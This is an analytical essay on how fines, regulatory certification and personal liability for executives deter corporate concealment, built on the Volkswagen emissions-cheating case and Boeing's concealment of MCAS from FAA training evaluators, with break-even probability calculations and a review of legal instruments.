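Worldwide, Volkswagen booked charges of €25.8 billion from 2015 to 2017. The two German orders added €1.8 billion in 2018, and later costs took the total past €30 billion. According to the *Litigation* section of Volkswagen's 2025 annual report, investors are still claiming about €8.6 billion, and the company is contesting a criminal indictment it has faced in Paris since February 2026.

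The German orders show how little a penalty deters when it mainly recovers the gain. Of the €1 billion that Volkswagen paid in its own case, €995 million recovered the gain and only €5 million was punishment, the most that German law allowed. If that order had been the only sanction, the break-even probability would have been 99.5 percent. American law supplied most of the deterrent, although most of the cars were sold in Europe. European customers bought about 8 million of them and, as of early 2018, had received no compensation.

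### The break-even probabilities

The table compares the gain per American car with five possible sanctions, converted at $1.11 to the euro. Omitting the equipment saves $444 a car, and the profit on a sale is about $1,240. A result above 100 percent means that cheating is profitable even if detection is certain.

| Sanction | Cost per car | Break-even on equipment saved | Break-even on profit from the sale |
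|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai-Kia fine | $91 | 490% | 1,370% |
| Hyundai-Kia fine, lost credits and required spending | $318 | 140% | 390% |
| American fines that Volkswagen paid | $7,400 | 6% | 17% |
| Maximum civil penalty under the Clean Air Act | $37,500 | 1.2% | 3.3% |
| All American costs | $43,100 | 1.0% | 2.9% |

Delay changes these results much less than it did for DuPont, because Volkswagen saved money from 2009 to 2015 and made most of its American payments soon afterwards. With an average gap of four and a half years and 5 percent interest, the last row's figure for equipment savings rises from 1.0 to 1.3 percent. Worldwide, the upper limit of €4.3 billion in savings, set against €30 billion in costs, gives a break-even probability of 14 percent.

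Storbeck calculated that shareholders had lost more than €140 in market value for every euro saved on the American cars, and concluded that cheating doesn't pay, which was right in hindsight. From the last row alone, one might also conclude that the managers must have put the chance of discovery below 1 percent, so that weak detection was the whole problem and the penalty was more than adequate.

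In the first two rows, by contrast, better detection would not have changed the managers' decision. If they expected to pay what Hyundai and Kia had paid, cheating was profitable even if regulators caught every car. It remained profitable with the cost of a recall added. In November 2014 the chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, received a memo that put the cost of dealing with the diesel problem in North America at about €20 million, or roughly $46 a car. Adding the $91 fine brings the total to $137, less than a third of the saving on equipment. Detection would have mattered only if managers had expected a more expensive repair. If they thought regulators would make them fit the missing equipment to every car at the factory price of $444, the sanction, including the fine, would be $535 and the break-even probability 83 percent.

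Volkswagen's own account of what it expected therefore does not support the claim that detection odds mattered more than the size of the penalty. The case also gives little support for raising the legal maximum. The Clean Air Act already allowed fines of up to $37,500 a car, or about $18 billion for 482,000 cars. Even a 2 percent chance of paying that would have been enough to deter a company that stood to gain only the savings on equipment. Volkswagen discounted the maximum because, as it later pointed out, no court or agency had ever imposed anything close to it. Craswell's point that deterrence depends on the odds the firm perceives applies equally to the fine the firm expects.

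The decision to cheat implies only that the chance of punishment multiplied by the sanction seemed smaller than the gain. Managers could have believed that punishment was unlikely or that the sanction would be small. If the gain is taken to be the equipment savings, managers who put the chance of punishment at one in three must have expected a sanction below about $1,330 a car, while those who put it at one in twenty could have expected anything up to about $8,900. The documents from 2015 suggest that the expected penalty was small, but the 2006 instruction not to get caught suggests that the supervisor expected to avoid detection.

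### From three test cars to an admission

The official test could not expose software that engineers had designed around it. Employees did not expose it either, although ProPublica reports that prosecutors identified more than 40 people involved, in at least four cities. The discovery came from outside the company, through road tests of three diesel cars that engineers at West Virginia University carried out for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-governmental research group. One car, a BMW, did well, but the other two, both Volkswagens, emitted up to about 40 times the laboratory limit.

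Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014. The chance of discovery had clearly risen, but the company kept hiding the software for another 17 months. A group of supervisors decided to conceal it while appearing to cooperate, and employees blamed the results on driving patterns and technical faults. In December 2014 Volkswagen offered to recalibrate the cars. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air-pollution regulator, then tested recalibrated cars and found them still over the limit.

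In July 2015 the California Air Resources Board (CARB) told Volkswagen that it would not certify the 2016 diesels until it got better answers. Supervisors first responded by preparing another false explanation, and on August 18 they approved a script for a meeting with CARB. According to the plea agreement, they wanted approval to sell the new models. At the next day's meeting, an employee disobeyed and said that the cars treated their emissions differently on test rollers and on the road. A supervisor formally admitted the defeat device on September 3, and the public learned of it 15 days later, when CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* announced the notice.

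### Why refusing certificates worked

To collect a fine, a government has to prove a violation or negotiate a settlement, and Volkswagen could delay both by giving false answers. A company seeking a certificate, however, has to satisfy the regulator. The unexplained results were reason enough for CARB to withhold approval, even though it did not yet know how the software worked. Volkswagen now lost sales with each further month of evasion.

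Volkswagen also had more at stake than the fine it says it expected. It had sold 482,000 of the cars over seven model years, or about 69,000 a year. At an average profit of €1,120 per car, losing those sales would have cost it about €77 million ($86 million) every year, roughly twice the $44 million fine implied by the Hyundai-Kia case. This rough estimate may be too high, since some customers would have bought a petrol model instead, but it also leaves out the damage to Volkswagen's plan to become the world's largest carmaker, which relied on American diesel sales.

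Refusing a certificate also takes away the gain G in Becker's condition, whereas a fine adds to the sanction S, because Volkswagen concealed in order to get approval to sell. Detection before a car goes on sale has the same effect. If regulators had tested the first diesels on the road in 2008, Volkswagen would have had no sales to profit from, and the size of the fine would have mattered much less.

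The low expected fine may have made it easier for Volkswagen to confess. The company says that it planned to disclose the software, agree on repairs and pay a penalty in line with earlier settlements. With $86 million a year at stake and an expected fine of $44 million, confessing would have paid for itself in about six months. If managers had foreseen a bill of $25 billion, they might have preferred to stop selling diesels in America, since losing $86 million a year forever is equivalent to losing only $860 million today at 10 percent interest. Leaving the market would not have ended the investigation into cars already on the road, so regulators might still have discovered the software. But the comparison fits Harford's finding that heavier fines for a violation can discourage honest reports of it.

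It is unclear how much the refusal contributed to the admission, because the admission began with one employee who ignored his instructions. By then CARB had also been asking increasingly specific questions for more than a year, and its own tests had ruled out the easier excuses.

Those tests seem to have been essential, because a similar threat failed earlier the same year when CARB relied on the company's own answer. In January 2015 CARB said it would not approve the 2016 models with Audi's larger 3.0-litre engine until Audi confirmed that they did not have the same problem. On March 24 Audi employees told CARB that the engines were not affected, and CARB approved the models the next day. In fact, these cars cheated by injecting less urea solution on the road than in the test.

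After the scandal broke, the California Air Resources Board (CARB) told all manufacturers that it would run additional tests on modern diesels (*Statement by CARB regarding enhanced testing of modern light-duty diesel engines*). By November 2, its tests had found evidence of defeat devices in the larger engines too (*Air Resources Board notifies Volkswagen about additional diesel engine violations*). Volkswagen denied it that day. On November 19, Audi admitted that it had left three emissions-control functions out of its applications, and conceded under questioning that one of them was a defeat device.

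## Boeing: concealing MCAS and the price of the criminal settlement

Prosecutors based Volkswagen's criminal fine on its customers' losses but Boeing's on the company's own savings, which produced a much smaller fine. Boeing had hidden from some American aviation regulators how widely MCAS, a piece of flight-control software, could operate on its 737 MAX airliner. The officials who set pilot training requirements learned of it only after the first of two crashes that killed 346 people.

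The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and they made its nose pitch up in a tight, fast, corkscrew-like turn. Airline pilots do not normally fly that manoeuvre, but the aircraft had to handle it acceptably to meet federal airworthiness standards. MCAS corrected this by automatically moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. *Boeing won't face a criminal conspiracy charge* (Yamat and Stengle, 2025) reports that in both crashes, faulty readings from a single sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not regain control.

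### What the training evaluators did not know

Two separate groups at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to assess the MAX. One judged whether it was airworthy. The other, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much extra training pilots of the older 737 would need, on a scale from Level A to Level E. Level B generally meant a few hours on a computer or tablet, and Level D meant sessions in a full-flight simulator.

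In June 2015, Boeing employees told the training evaluators that MCAS could activate only in the high-speed turn, at about 0.6 to 0.8 times the speed of sound. Boeing later lowered the minimum to 0.2, so MCAS could activate at nearly any flight speed, including the low speeds around takeoff and landing. Boeing told the airworthiness group about the change but not the training evaluators, who provisionally chose Level B in August 2016. Boeing accepted this account in the Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025).

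Three months later Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, Mark Forkner, noticed MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Boeing admitted that the two men deliberately withheld this fact from then on, although a jury later acquitted Forkner of fraud. Within days of the simulator session, Forkner asked the evaluators to delete MCAS from their draft report, saying it worked only outside normal flight, and they agreed. The final report, in July 2017, required Level B training and did not mention MCAS. The manuals that US airlines gave their pilots did not mention it either.

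Another office of the FAA therefore had the information the training evaluators lacked all along. DuPont's and Volkswagen's regulators needed a lawsuit or a road test to discover what the companies knew, whereas the evaluators could have asked their own colleagues. But the two FAA groups had different staff and reporting lines, and for nearly two years nobody connected what the two groups knew.

### What simulator training would have cost

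One of Boeing's stated objectives for the MAX was to keep the training requirement at Level B or below. Managers told engineers that their designs could not trigger more extensive training, according to a Reuters report cited in City A.M.'s *Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle U.S. criminal probe*. An airline that needed Level D training would have to pay for time on simulators, which cost millions of dollars each, and take pilots off passenger flights. Avoiding that expense gave airlines already flying 737s a good reason to choose the MAX over its new Airbus rival.

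In a December 2011 contract, Boeing had also agreed to cut the price of each MAX it delivered to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. AirInsight quotes this term from the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

Boeing estimated that simulator training would have cost it $243.6 million, and prosecutors adopted that figure as the gain from the offence. It is unclear how much of the estimate consisted of discounts like Southwest's. Discounts of $1 million each on 244 aircraft would account for all of it.

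Boeing's true gain could have been larger, because the estimate covers only the costs it avoided, not the sales it might have lost to Airbus. Suppose Boeing would also have lost 50 sales if simulator training had been required, at a hypothetical profit of $5 million each. The gain would then be $494 million, about twice the official estimate.

The gain from concealment could also have been smaller. The estimate assumes that the evaluators would have required simulator training if they had known the truth, but they might have accepted a page about MCAS in the manual. If the chance of a simulator requirement was only 50 percent, the expected gain was $122 million. Forkner may have had a lower figure in mind, since he joked in a 2014 email that losing Level B would make him the man who cost Boeing "tens of millions of dollars".

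### How prosecutors set the fine

In January 2021 Boeing settled a charge of conspiring to defraud the United States. The Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* contains the calculation of the fine under the Sentencing Guidelines:

1. The offence started at level 6. Prosecutors added 26 levels because the gain exceeded $150 million and 2 for sophisticated means, for a total of 34.
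2. Boeing's gain was larger than the fine in the Guidelines table for level 34, so the gain of $243.6 million became the base fine.
3. Boeing's culpability score started at 5. Prosecutors added 2 points because an employee with substantial authority had taken part, and subtracted 2 because the company had cooperated and accepted responsibility.
4. A score of 5 allows a fine of one to two times the base, or $243.6 million to $487.2 million.
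5. The two sides agreed on the bottom of the range.

The fine was therefore exactly equal to Boeing's estimate of its training savings. With S equal to G, the break-even probability is 100 percent. Becker's condition becomes

p × $243.6 million > $243.6 million,

which no probability can satisfy. If Boeing had been certain of punishment, the fine would have left it exactly where it would have been had it told the truth. At a one-in-three chance of detection, the expected fine is $81 million and concealment leaves the company $162 million ahead on average. A fine large enough to offset those odds would have to exceed $731 million, well above the legal maximum.

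Delay further reduced the fine's effective cost. If Boeing made the saving in mid-2017, when the FAA published the training requirement, and could earn 5 percent a year on the money, the fine it paid in 2021 was equivalent to $205 million in mid-2017. On those assumptions, a company facing only this fine would have profited from concealment even if it had been certain to be caught.

Lawyers for some of the victims' families argued that senior executives had taken part in the concealment. If prosecutors had agreed, they would have added 5 points to Boeing's culpability score instead of 2. The fine range would then have started at $390 million, and the break-even probability would have been 62 percent. Prosecutors replied that they had no evidence to prove that senior executives were involved.

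### Fines, compensation and the grounding

News reports put the 2021 settlement at $2.5 billion, but less than 10 percent of that was a fine. Boeing settled again in 2025, after prosecutors found that it had broken the terms of the first settlement. The table lists each payment separately.

| Year | Payment | Recipient | Amount ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Criminal fine | U.S. Treasury | 243.6 |
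| 2021 | Compensation for the grounding | Airlines | 1,770 |
| 2021 | Compensation for the crashes | Victims' families | 500 |
| 2025 | Criminal fine | U.S. Treasury | 243.6 |
| 2025 | Further compensation for the crashes | Victims' families | 444.5 |
| 2025 | Compliance, quality and safety spending | Boeing's own programmes | 455 |
| | Total | | 3,656.7 |

The settlement's largest item, $1.77 billion for airlines, added little to what Boeing already expected to pay. Boeing could subtract anything it had already paid airlines for the grounding, and according to Air Freight News, it had set aside the full amount before it settled.

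The $944.5 million for the families averages about $2.7 million for each person who died. The families could also sue Boeing for damages. The first civil trial over the Ethiopian crash opened in November 2025.

Boeing must spend the $455 million in the last row on itself. This is a weaker sanction than a fine of the same size, because some of the money is for work that a careful manufacturer would do anyway. Boeing can also count spending from July 2024, ten months before it signed the agreement.

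All of these sums are small compared with the cost of the grounding. Regulators kept the MAX out of service for 20 months, and by January 2021 Boeing estimated its total expenses from the crisis at more than $20 billion. The 2021 fine was about 1 percent of that.

### A penalty that depended on a crash

Against costs of $20 billion, a gain of $243.6 million has a break-even probability of 1.2 percent, close to the 1.0 percent for Volkswagen's savings on equipment. On that figure, Boeing had a strong financial reason to tell the truth. But most of Boeing's costs arose because two aircraft crashed, whereas Volkswagen's car owners could demand their money back once the cheating became public, even though no car had failed on the road.

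If an evaluator had discovered the omission in 2017, there would have been no deaths to compensate and probably no long grounding. Boeing would have faced a fine and perhaps an order to provide simulator training after all. The expected sanction therefore has two parts, and concealment is deterred when

a × A + d × F > G.

Here a is the chance that an accident exposes the concealment, and A is what the company then loses. The chance of discovery without an accident is d, and F is what the company loses in that case.

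If A is $20 billion and F and G are each $243.6 million, concealment stops paying once the chance of an accident exceeds 1.2 percent, assuming discovery without an accident is impossible. If the chance of discovery without an accident is one in three, the threshold falls only to 0.8 percent. If the FAA also orders all the simulator training that Boeing had avoided, F doubles to $487.2 million and the threshold falls to 0.4 percent.

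A manager who thought MCAS dangerous should have been alarmed by even a 1 or 2 percent chance of a crash, and would have had strong reasons to speak up whatever the law said. But one who thought it harmless would have put the chance near zero, so the $20 billion would hardly have affected the decision. That left only the second part, d times F, which was too small to deter. The facts Boeing admitted do not suggest that Forkner or his colleague expected an accident. Forkner told the evaluators that MCAS operated "way outside the normal operating envelope", which was false but may have helped him think of the omission as a matter of paperwork.

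Polinsky and Shavell's argument for punishing dangerous acts as well as the harm they cause applies here. A large enough penalty for misleading the FAA would deter even someone who did not foresee a crash.

Concealment may also have made an accident more likely. In *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), three judges of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, attributed the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes to MCAS. If they are right, a company that hides a danger lowers d but raises a, because the people who could prevent an accident do not know about the danger.

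Discovery through a crash also came too late to protect the public. The training evaluators learned how widely MCAS could operate after Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people. Forkner's former colleague, who had succeeded him as chief technical pilot, told one of the evaluators that he had not known either, although he and Forkner had discussed it in writing two years earlier. The MAX was still flying on March 10, 2019, when Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed and killed 157 people. The United States grounded the aircraft three days later.

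### From deferral to breach

The 2021 agreement suspended the prosecution for three years. Prosecutors decided against an independent monitor, who would have checked Boeing's compliance and reported to the government. They reasoned that the misconduct was not pervasive, that senior management had not facilitated it, and that other Boeing employees had told the FAA's airworthiness staff about the change to MCAS.

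In January 2024, days before Boeing's three-year settlement term ended, a door plug panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. That May, the Department of Justice's public record of the case, *United States v. The Boeing Company*, listed Boeing as in breach. Prosecutors found that Boeing had failed to extend its anti-fraud controls to its factories, a breach that did not involve MCAS. Managers there gave priority to keeping aircraft moving down the line.

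The factory problem also affected the accuracy of what Boeing told the FAA. Mechanics and inspectors stamp a record when they finish each step, and Boeing relies on those stamps when it certifies an aircraft as airworthy. Boeing had received hundreds of internal reports of improper stamping. In April 2024 it told prosecutors about stamps at its 787 plant in South Carolina that falsely showed unfinished steps as complete. A $243.6 million fine and three years under threat of prosecution had evidently not made Boeing's records reliable, though prosecutors credited it with considerable improvements in other areas.

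In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty. The Department of Justice's *Government Status Report and Proposed Plea Agreement* (2024) raised the fine to the legal maximum of $487.2 million, with credit for the half Boeing had already paid, and required three years of probation and an independent monitor. Counting both halves lowers the break-even probability from 100 to 50 percent. However, Boeing owed the second half only because it broke the first agreement, so nobody deciding in 2016 whether to mislead the FAA would have had reason to expect it.

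Many families thought the plea was far too lenient. Law360's *DOJ Tells Judge Boeing Plea Is The Best The Govt Could Do* (2024) reports that they called it "rotten" and "morally reprehensible" at a hearing in October 2024, while prosecutors said it was the best they could do. Judge Reed O'Connor of the federal district court in Fort Worth rejected the plea that December, partly because Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of monitor.

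### The 2025 agreement and its critics

In May 2025 prosecutors agreed to drop the charge in return for the second $243.6 million fine, more money for the families and the $455 million in spending. The package came to about $1.1 billion. Only about a fifth of that was fines, although the Fifth Circuit's opinion describes the whole amount that way. Boeing no longer had to plead guilty or accept an independent monitor, and could choose its own compliance consultant. The families of 110 victims supported the deal or did not oppose it, while nearly 100 families objected.

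The Justice Department had explained most of its reasoning the year before, when it defended the plea in the *Government's Consolidated Response in Support of the Proposed Plea Agreement* (2024). Prosecutors wrote that they had interviewed more than 120 witnesses and collected over 15 million documents. They said they could prove that Boeing had deceived the FAA and saved $243.6 million, but could not prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the deception had caused the crashes or that anyone had gained or lost more than that.

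They also believed more serious charges were unavailable. Federal manslaughter law did not cover the crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia, and a court had already ruled in Forkner's case that MCAS was not an aircraft "part" under the law against fraud in aircraft parts. A conspiracy trial would largely have repeated Forkner's, which had ended in acquittal. Even after a conviction, a jury could have found a smaller gain, which could have reduced the maximum fine to as little as $500,000.

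In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), O'Connor called the claimed risk of losing at trial "unserious", because Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession to every element of the crime. Forkner's acquittal did not change his view, because Forkner's defence had been that he was a scapegoat for the company's failings. O'Connor also thought it contradictory to insist in 2024 that Boeing needed an independent monitor to reform and then let it pick a consultant a year later. He concluded that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability" for public safety.

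His criticism is persuasive on conviction and monitoring. A monitor whom Boeing did not choose would probably have raised the chance of detecting further false records, and a bigger fine could not have substituted for that higher chance. But a conviction alone would not have increased the fine, because Boeing was already paying the maximum allowed for a gain of $243.6 million.

Only proof of a larger loss could have raised that limit. Boeing had agreed in 2021 that the grounding caused its airline customers $1.77 billion in direct financial harm. If prosecutors had proved that the deception caused the grounding, the maximum fine would have been twice that loss, or $3.54 billion, and the break-even probability would have been 7 percent. O'Connor had ruled in 2022 that Boeing's crime directly and proximately harmed the families, but that ruling concerned their rights as crime victims and required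 only that the link be more likely than not. Prosecutors said much of the expert testimony behind it would have been inadmissible before a jury.

Prosecutors will face this difficulty wherever a company hides a technical fact. Several steps separate a misleading email to a regulator from a crash, including the design of the sensor, the airline's maintenance and the pilots' response, and a defence lawyer can dispute each one. If prosecutors cannot prove every step, they have to base the fine on the company's gain, which in Boeing's case allowed a much smaller fine.

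### Dismissal and appeal

On November 6, 2025, O'Connor dismissed the charge despite his objections. A federal judge can refuse a prosecutor's request to drop a case only in narrow circumstances, such as bad faith, and he found none. The prosecutors had also consulted the families before settling, which the law requires and which they had failed to do in 2021.

Some of the families asked the Fifth Circuit to overturn both agreements, and it refused on March 31, 2026. The judges held that the challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot because Boeing's breach had released the government from it. They also found that prosecutors had treated the families lawfully in 2025. The families' central complaint was that dropping the case was against the public interest, but the judges ruled that the victims' rights law gave them no power to review that decision.

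The families then asked the full court to rehear the case. *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal* (Chiem, 2026) reports their argument that the ruling lets corporate defendants exploit a mootness "loophole". In this case, Boeing's own misconduct had put the first agreement beyond challenge. The court denied the petition on May 22, 2026, and issued an amended opinion. Its judgment took effect on June 18.

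Judges could therefore reject a guilty plea they considered too lenient, but they could not force a trial or impose a harsher settlement. A company estimating S in such a case mainly has to predict what prosecutors will accept. Boeing still faces some risk because prosecutors can bring the original charge again if it breaks the terms of the 2025 agreement. The agreement runs for two years, unless prosecutors end it early or extend it by up to a year.

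## Executive liability: punishing the people who decide

Boeing paid both of its criminal fines with its shareholders' money, although it was employees who misled the FAA. Managers who decide to conceal something have their own gains and risks to consider. Concealment may bring a manager a bonus or a promotion within a year or two, or just spare them from telling a superior about a failure. The company's fine comes much later, when the manager may have retired or changed jobs. Shapira and Zingales found that coverage of the PFOA story didn't even mention the DuPont decision-makers of the 1980s who had not died or retired by the time it broke.

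### When concealment pays only the manager

The invented company would gain $10 million by hiding the defect but lose $50 million if it were discovered. At a 30 percent chance of discovery, concealment costs shareholders $5 million on average. Now suppose the manager responsible for the product gets a $300,000 bonus if it launches on time, which is possible only if the defect stays hidden. Any discovery would come five years later, when there is a 50 percent chance that the manager will still be there to take the blame and lose $1 million in earnings.

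Concealment pays the manager if

b > p × q × L / (1 + r)^t,

where b is the bonus, p is the chance of discovery, q is the chance that the manager takes the blame, L is what the manager then loses, r is the interest rate and t is the delay in years. At 5 percent interest, the right-hand side is about $118,000, so the manager comes out $182,000 ahead.

The company's break-even probability of detection is 20 percent, but the manager's is 77 percent. When the probability is between those two figures, concealment hurts shareholders but benefits the manager who decides. Doubling the company's fine does not affect the manager's calculation directly, so it helps only if it leads the board to watch managers more closely or punish them more heavily.

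### Why dismissal may not be enough

A board that wants honest reports can dismiss a dishonest manager or sue for damages. In *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, Polinsky and Shavell (1993) ask why the state should punish employees as well if the company already pays for all the harm they do. They answer that a company has limited power over its employees. A dismissed employee can find another job, and the company can collect a court judgment only from assets it can locate. The state can collect more, because someone who faces jail for not paying a fine will borrow from friends and relatives to pay it.

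In their example, an accident would cause $500,000 of harm. It has a 4 percent chance of happening if an employee is careless and a 1 percent chance if the employee takes care. Taking care costs the employee $2,000 in effort, but it is worthwhile because it reduces the expected harm from $20,000 to $5,000. The employee will take the job only if it is worth at least $30,000 after subtracting the cost of any care, and the worst the company can do after an accident is withhold the wage.

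To cover the cost of care, the company would have to offer a wage of $32,323, payable only if there is no accident. But a careless employee would still receive that wage 96 percent of the time, for an average of $31,030, while a careful one would end up with $30,000 after subtracting the cost of care. The employee is therefore careless even though the company is fully liable.

If the state adds a $100,000 fine after an accident, the wage has to rise to $33,333 to compensate for the risk. A careless employee can then expect only $28,000, so employees do better by taking care. Any fine above $34,000 would be enough. The company's total cost per employee also falls, from $50,000 to $38,000. Polinsky and Shavell would reduce the company's liability by whatever the employee pays, so that their combined payments equal the harm and the product is priced correctly.

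Polinsky and Shavell turn to prison when the harm is so large that no employee could pay a sufficient fine. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) similarly treat prison as a second-best option when an individual's assets or a statutory cap keep fines too low. Polinsky and Shavell thought that even chief executives were unlikely to be worth several million dollars, except perhaps at very large companies. That estimate looks dated given executive pay, but their argument still holds because the costs of a case like Boeing's reach $20 billion.

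They also argued that the company should pay whenever harm occurs, so that its prices reflect the danger, but that employees should be punished only for falling below a set standard of care. Employees then have a strong incentive to meet the standard, because doing so spares them any punishment. If the courts make no mistakes, the state rarely has to imprison them.

The model fits concealment imperfectly because it assumes that the company wants its employees to take care. If the chance of discovery in the invented company's case were 10 percent, concealment would earn the shareholders $5 million on average, and the board would have a financial reason to reward the manager for it. A personal fine of $100,000 would add only $10,000 to the expected cost, which a slightly larger bonus could cover. Individual punishment therefore works best when the company also has something to lose, or when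 it cannot bear the punishment on the manager's behalf.

### Prison

An employer cannot serve an executive's prison sentence. Open Casebook explains that prison also extends deterrence beyond what the person owns. Suppose the manager with the $300,000 bonus considers prison as bad as losing $10 million, and has a one-in-ten chance of going there if the concealment is discovered. With a 0.3 chance of discovery, the expected cost is 0.3 × 0.1 × $10 million, or $235,000 after discounting for five years. This exceeds the $182,000 the manager would otherwise have gained, so even a small chance of prison makes honesty the better choice.

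But prosecutors usually have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendant knew about the deception. Most of the other instruments are meant to avoid this difficulty, either by making executives sign off on information or by punishing them for failing to prevent a violation.

### Signing for the accounts

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the chief executive and chief financial officer of every listed American company to certify its periodic reports. They must state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the company's system for reporting information to them. An officer who knowingly certifies a report that breaks the rules faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the false certification is wilful.

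The signature makes it harder for an executive to blame subordinates, which is why many executives ask their subordinates to sign certificates too. Prosecutors must still prove that the executive knew about the wrongdoing. Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the certification rule. Five of his former finance chiefs admitted taking part in the fraud, but a jury acquitted him in 2005.

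The certificate also covers what investors need to know, which may not include a technical fact. A chief executive could have truthfully certified Boeing's accounts in 2017 without knowing what the pilots' manual left out. Requiring a similar signature on safety reports would be more useful against technical concealment, if the person signing had to make reasonable inquiries first.

### Liability for failing to prevent a violation

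The responsible corporate officer doctrine goes furthest in removing the need to prove that an executive knew about a violation. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of a national supermarket chain, over a rat infestation in a Baltimore food warehouse. Park had delegated the problem to others. The Court held that prosecutors only had to show that he had the authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation and had failed to do so. An executive who was powerless to prevent a violation has a defence.

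Park was fined $250. In 2016, a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for Jack and Peter DeCoster, who ran an egg company that caused a large salmonella outbreak. The government accepted that they had not known the eggs were contaminated. The doctrine applies mainly to food and drugs, where a first offence without intent is a misdemeanour punishable by up to one year in prison. It would not have made Boeing's executives liable for what the company's pilots told the FAA.

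Britain introduced a regulatory version for banks in 2016 and later extended it to most financial firms. Under the senior managers regime, regulators must approve the holder of each senior post, and the firm must give the regulators a statement of that person's responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can fine or ban the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. This is close to the negligence standard that Polinsky and Shavell recommend for employees. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably but dropped the idea before the regime began, so the regulator must prove that they did not.

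The statement of responsibilities prevents a common problem in large organisations, where everyone involved can plausibly say that the matter belonged to someone else. Polinsky and Shavell noted that an employee who works in a team may expect to avoid blame even inside the company. Naming one person in advance raises q, the manager's chance of taking the blame.

Regulators have punished few senior managers under the regime so far. The best-known is Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays. They fined him £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower, and later banned and fined him for approving a letter that misled them about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A tribunal upheld the ban in 2025 and set that fine at £1.1 million. Both cases concerned Staley's own conduct, so they show little about how the regime would apply to a manager who failed to notice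 what others were hiding.

### Taking back pay

A clawback recovers pay that an executive has already received. Sarbanes-Oxley lets the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recover a year's bonuses and share-sale profits from the chief executive and chief financial officer if misconduct forces the company to correct its accounts. Since late 2023, American stock exchanges have also required listed companies to recover excess performance pay from the three years before a correction, regardless of who was at fault. Companies cannot reimburse executives for the loss.

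Both rules apply only when a company corrects its accounts. If a company hides a test result and earns real profits from the product, its accounts may be accurate, in which case the executives keep their bonuses.

Postponing a bonus deters concealment better than trying to recover it. If the manager in the example had to return the $300,000 on discovery, without interest, the average gain from concealment would fall from $182,000 to $112,000. If the company instead held the bonus back for five years and cancelled it on discovery, the gain would fall to $47,000. Deferral also spares the company a lawsuit against someone who may have spent the money. For this reason, British banks have to defer part of their senior managers' bonuses for several years. Neither measure is enough to deter the manager in the example, who still has a 70 percent chance of keeping the bonus.

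### The board's duty to ask

Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, requires directors to oversee the company's compliance with the law. Under the *Caremark* decision of 1996 and later cases, shareholders can hold directors liable for making no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting problems to the board, or for consciously ignoring the warnings it produced. Poor judgment is not enough. For many years courts dismissed nearly all such claims early.

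That began to change in 2019, when Delaware's highest court allowed a claim against directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak. The board had no committee or regular procedure for food safety. In 2021 a judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing, whose board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not regularly discuss it. In 2023 another judge held that senior officers owe a similar duty.

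These decisions give a board a reason to find out about safety tests before a regulator does. Shapira and Zingales also want courts to adjust the duty so that information moves from the bottom of a company to the top. But the duty is a weak financial threat. Boeing's directors settled the 2021 case for $237.5 million, all of it paid by their insurers.

### What happens to managers who are caught

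Managers can suffer considerably even without these special rules. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation*, followed all 2,206 people whom American authorities identified as responsible in 788 enforcement actions between 1978 and 2006. By the end of the proceedings, 93 percent had lost their jobs, and most had been explicitly fired. Managers were more likely to be dismissed when the misconduct had cost shareholders more and when the company was better governed. They also lost money on their shares, paid fines, and faced restrictions on future employment. Twenty-eight percent faced criminal charges and penalties, including prison sentences that averaged 4.3 years.

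On this evidence, L is large for a manager whom the authorities name. But the 93 percent figure excludes colleagues who took part and were never named, and it includes some managers who would have left anyway during the years of proceedings. Managers must also be caught before they can be punished, and if only one accounting fraud in three comes to light, as Dyck and colleagues estimated, a manager who misstates the accounts has at most a 9 percent chance of a criminal penalty.

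Punishment may also have become milder since. A later study by Rajgopal, Amiram and Huang covers 237 cases from 2003 to 2015, when, according to CPA Practice Advisor's summary, enforcement priorities shifted and the consequences eased. All of this research concerns false accounting. There is no comparable count for managers who conceal technical facts. The outcomes at Volkswagen and Boeing are the best available comparison, but two companies are too few to establish a rate.

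### Volkswagen and Boeing

The table runs from junior to senior within each company.

| Position | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Volkswagen engineer (James Liang) | 40 months in prison, United States, 2017 |
| Volkswagen's contact with American regulators (Oliver Schmidt) | Seven years in prison, United States, 2017 |
| Volkswagen department head | One year and ten months, suspended, under appeal |
| Volkswagen head of drive electronics | Two years and seven months in prison, under appeal |
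| Volkswagen head of diesel engine development | Four and a half years in prison, under appeal |
| Member of the Volkswagen brand's development board (Heinz-Jakob Neusser) | One year and three months, suspended, under appeal |
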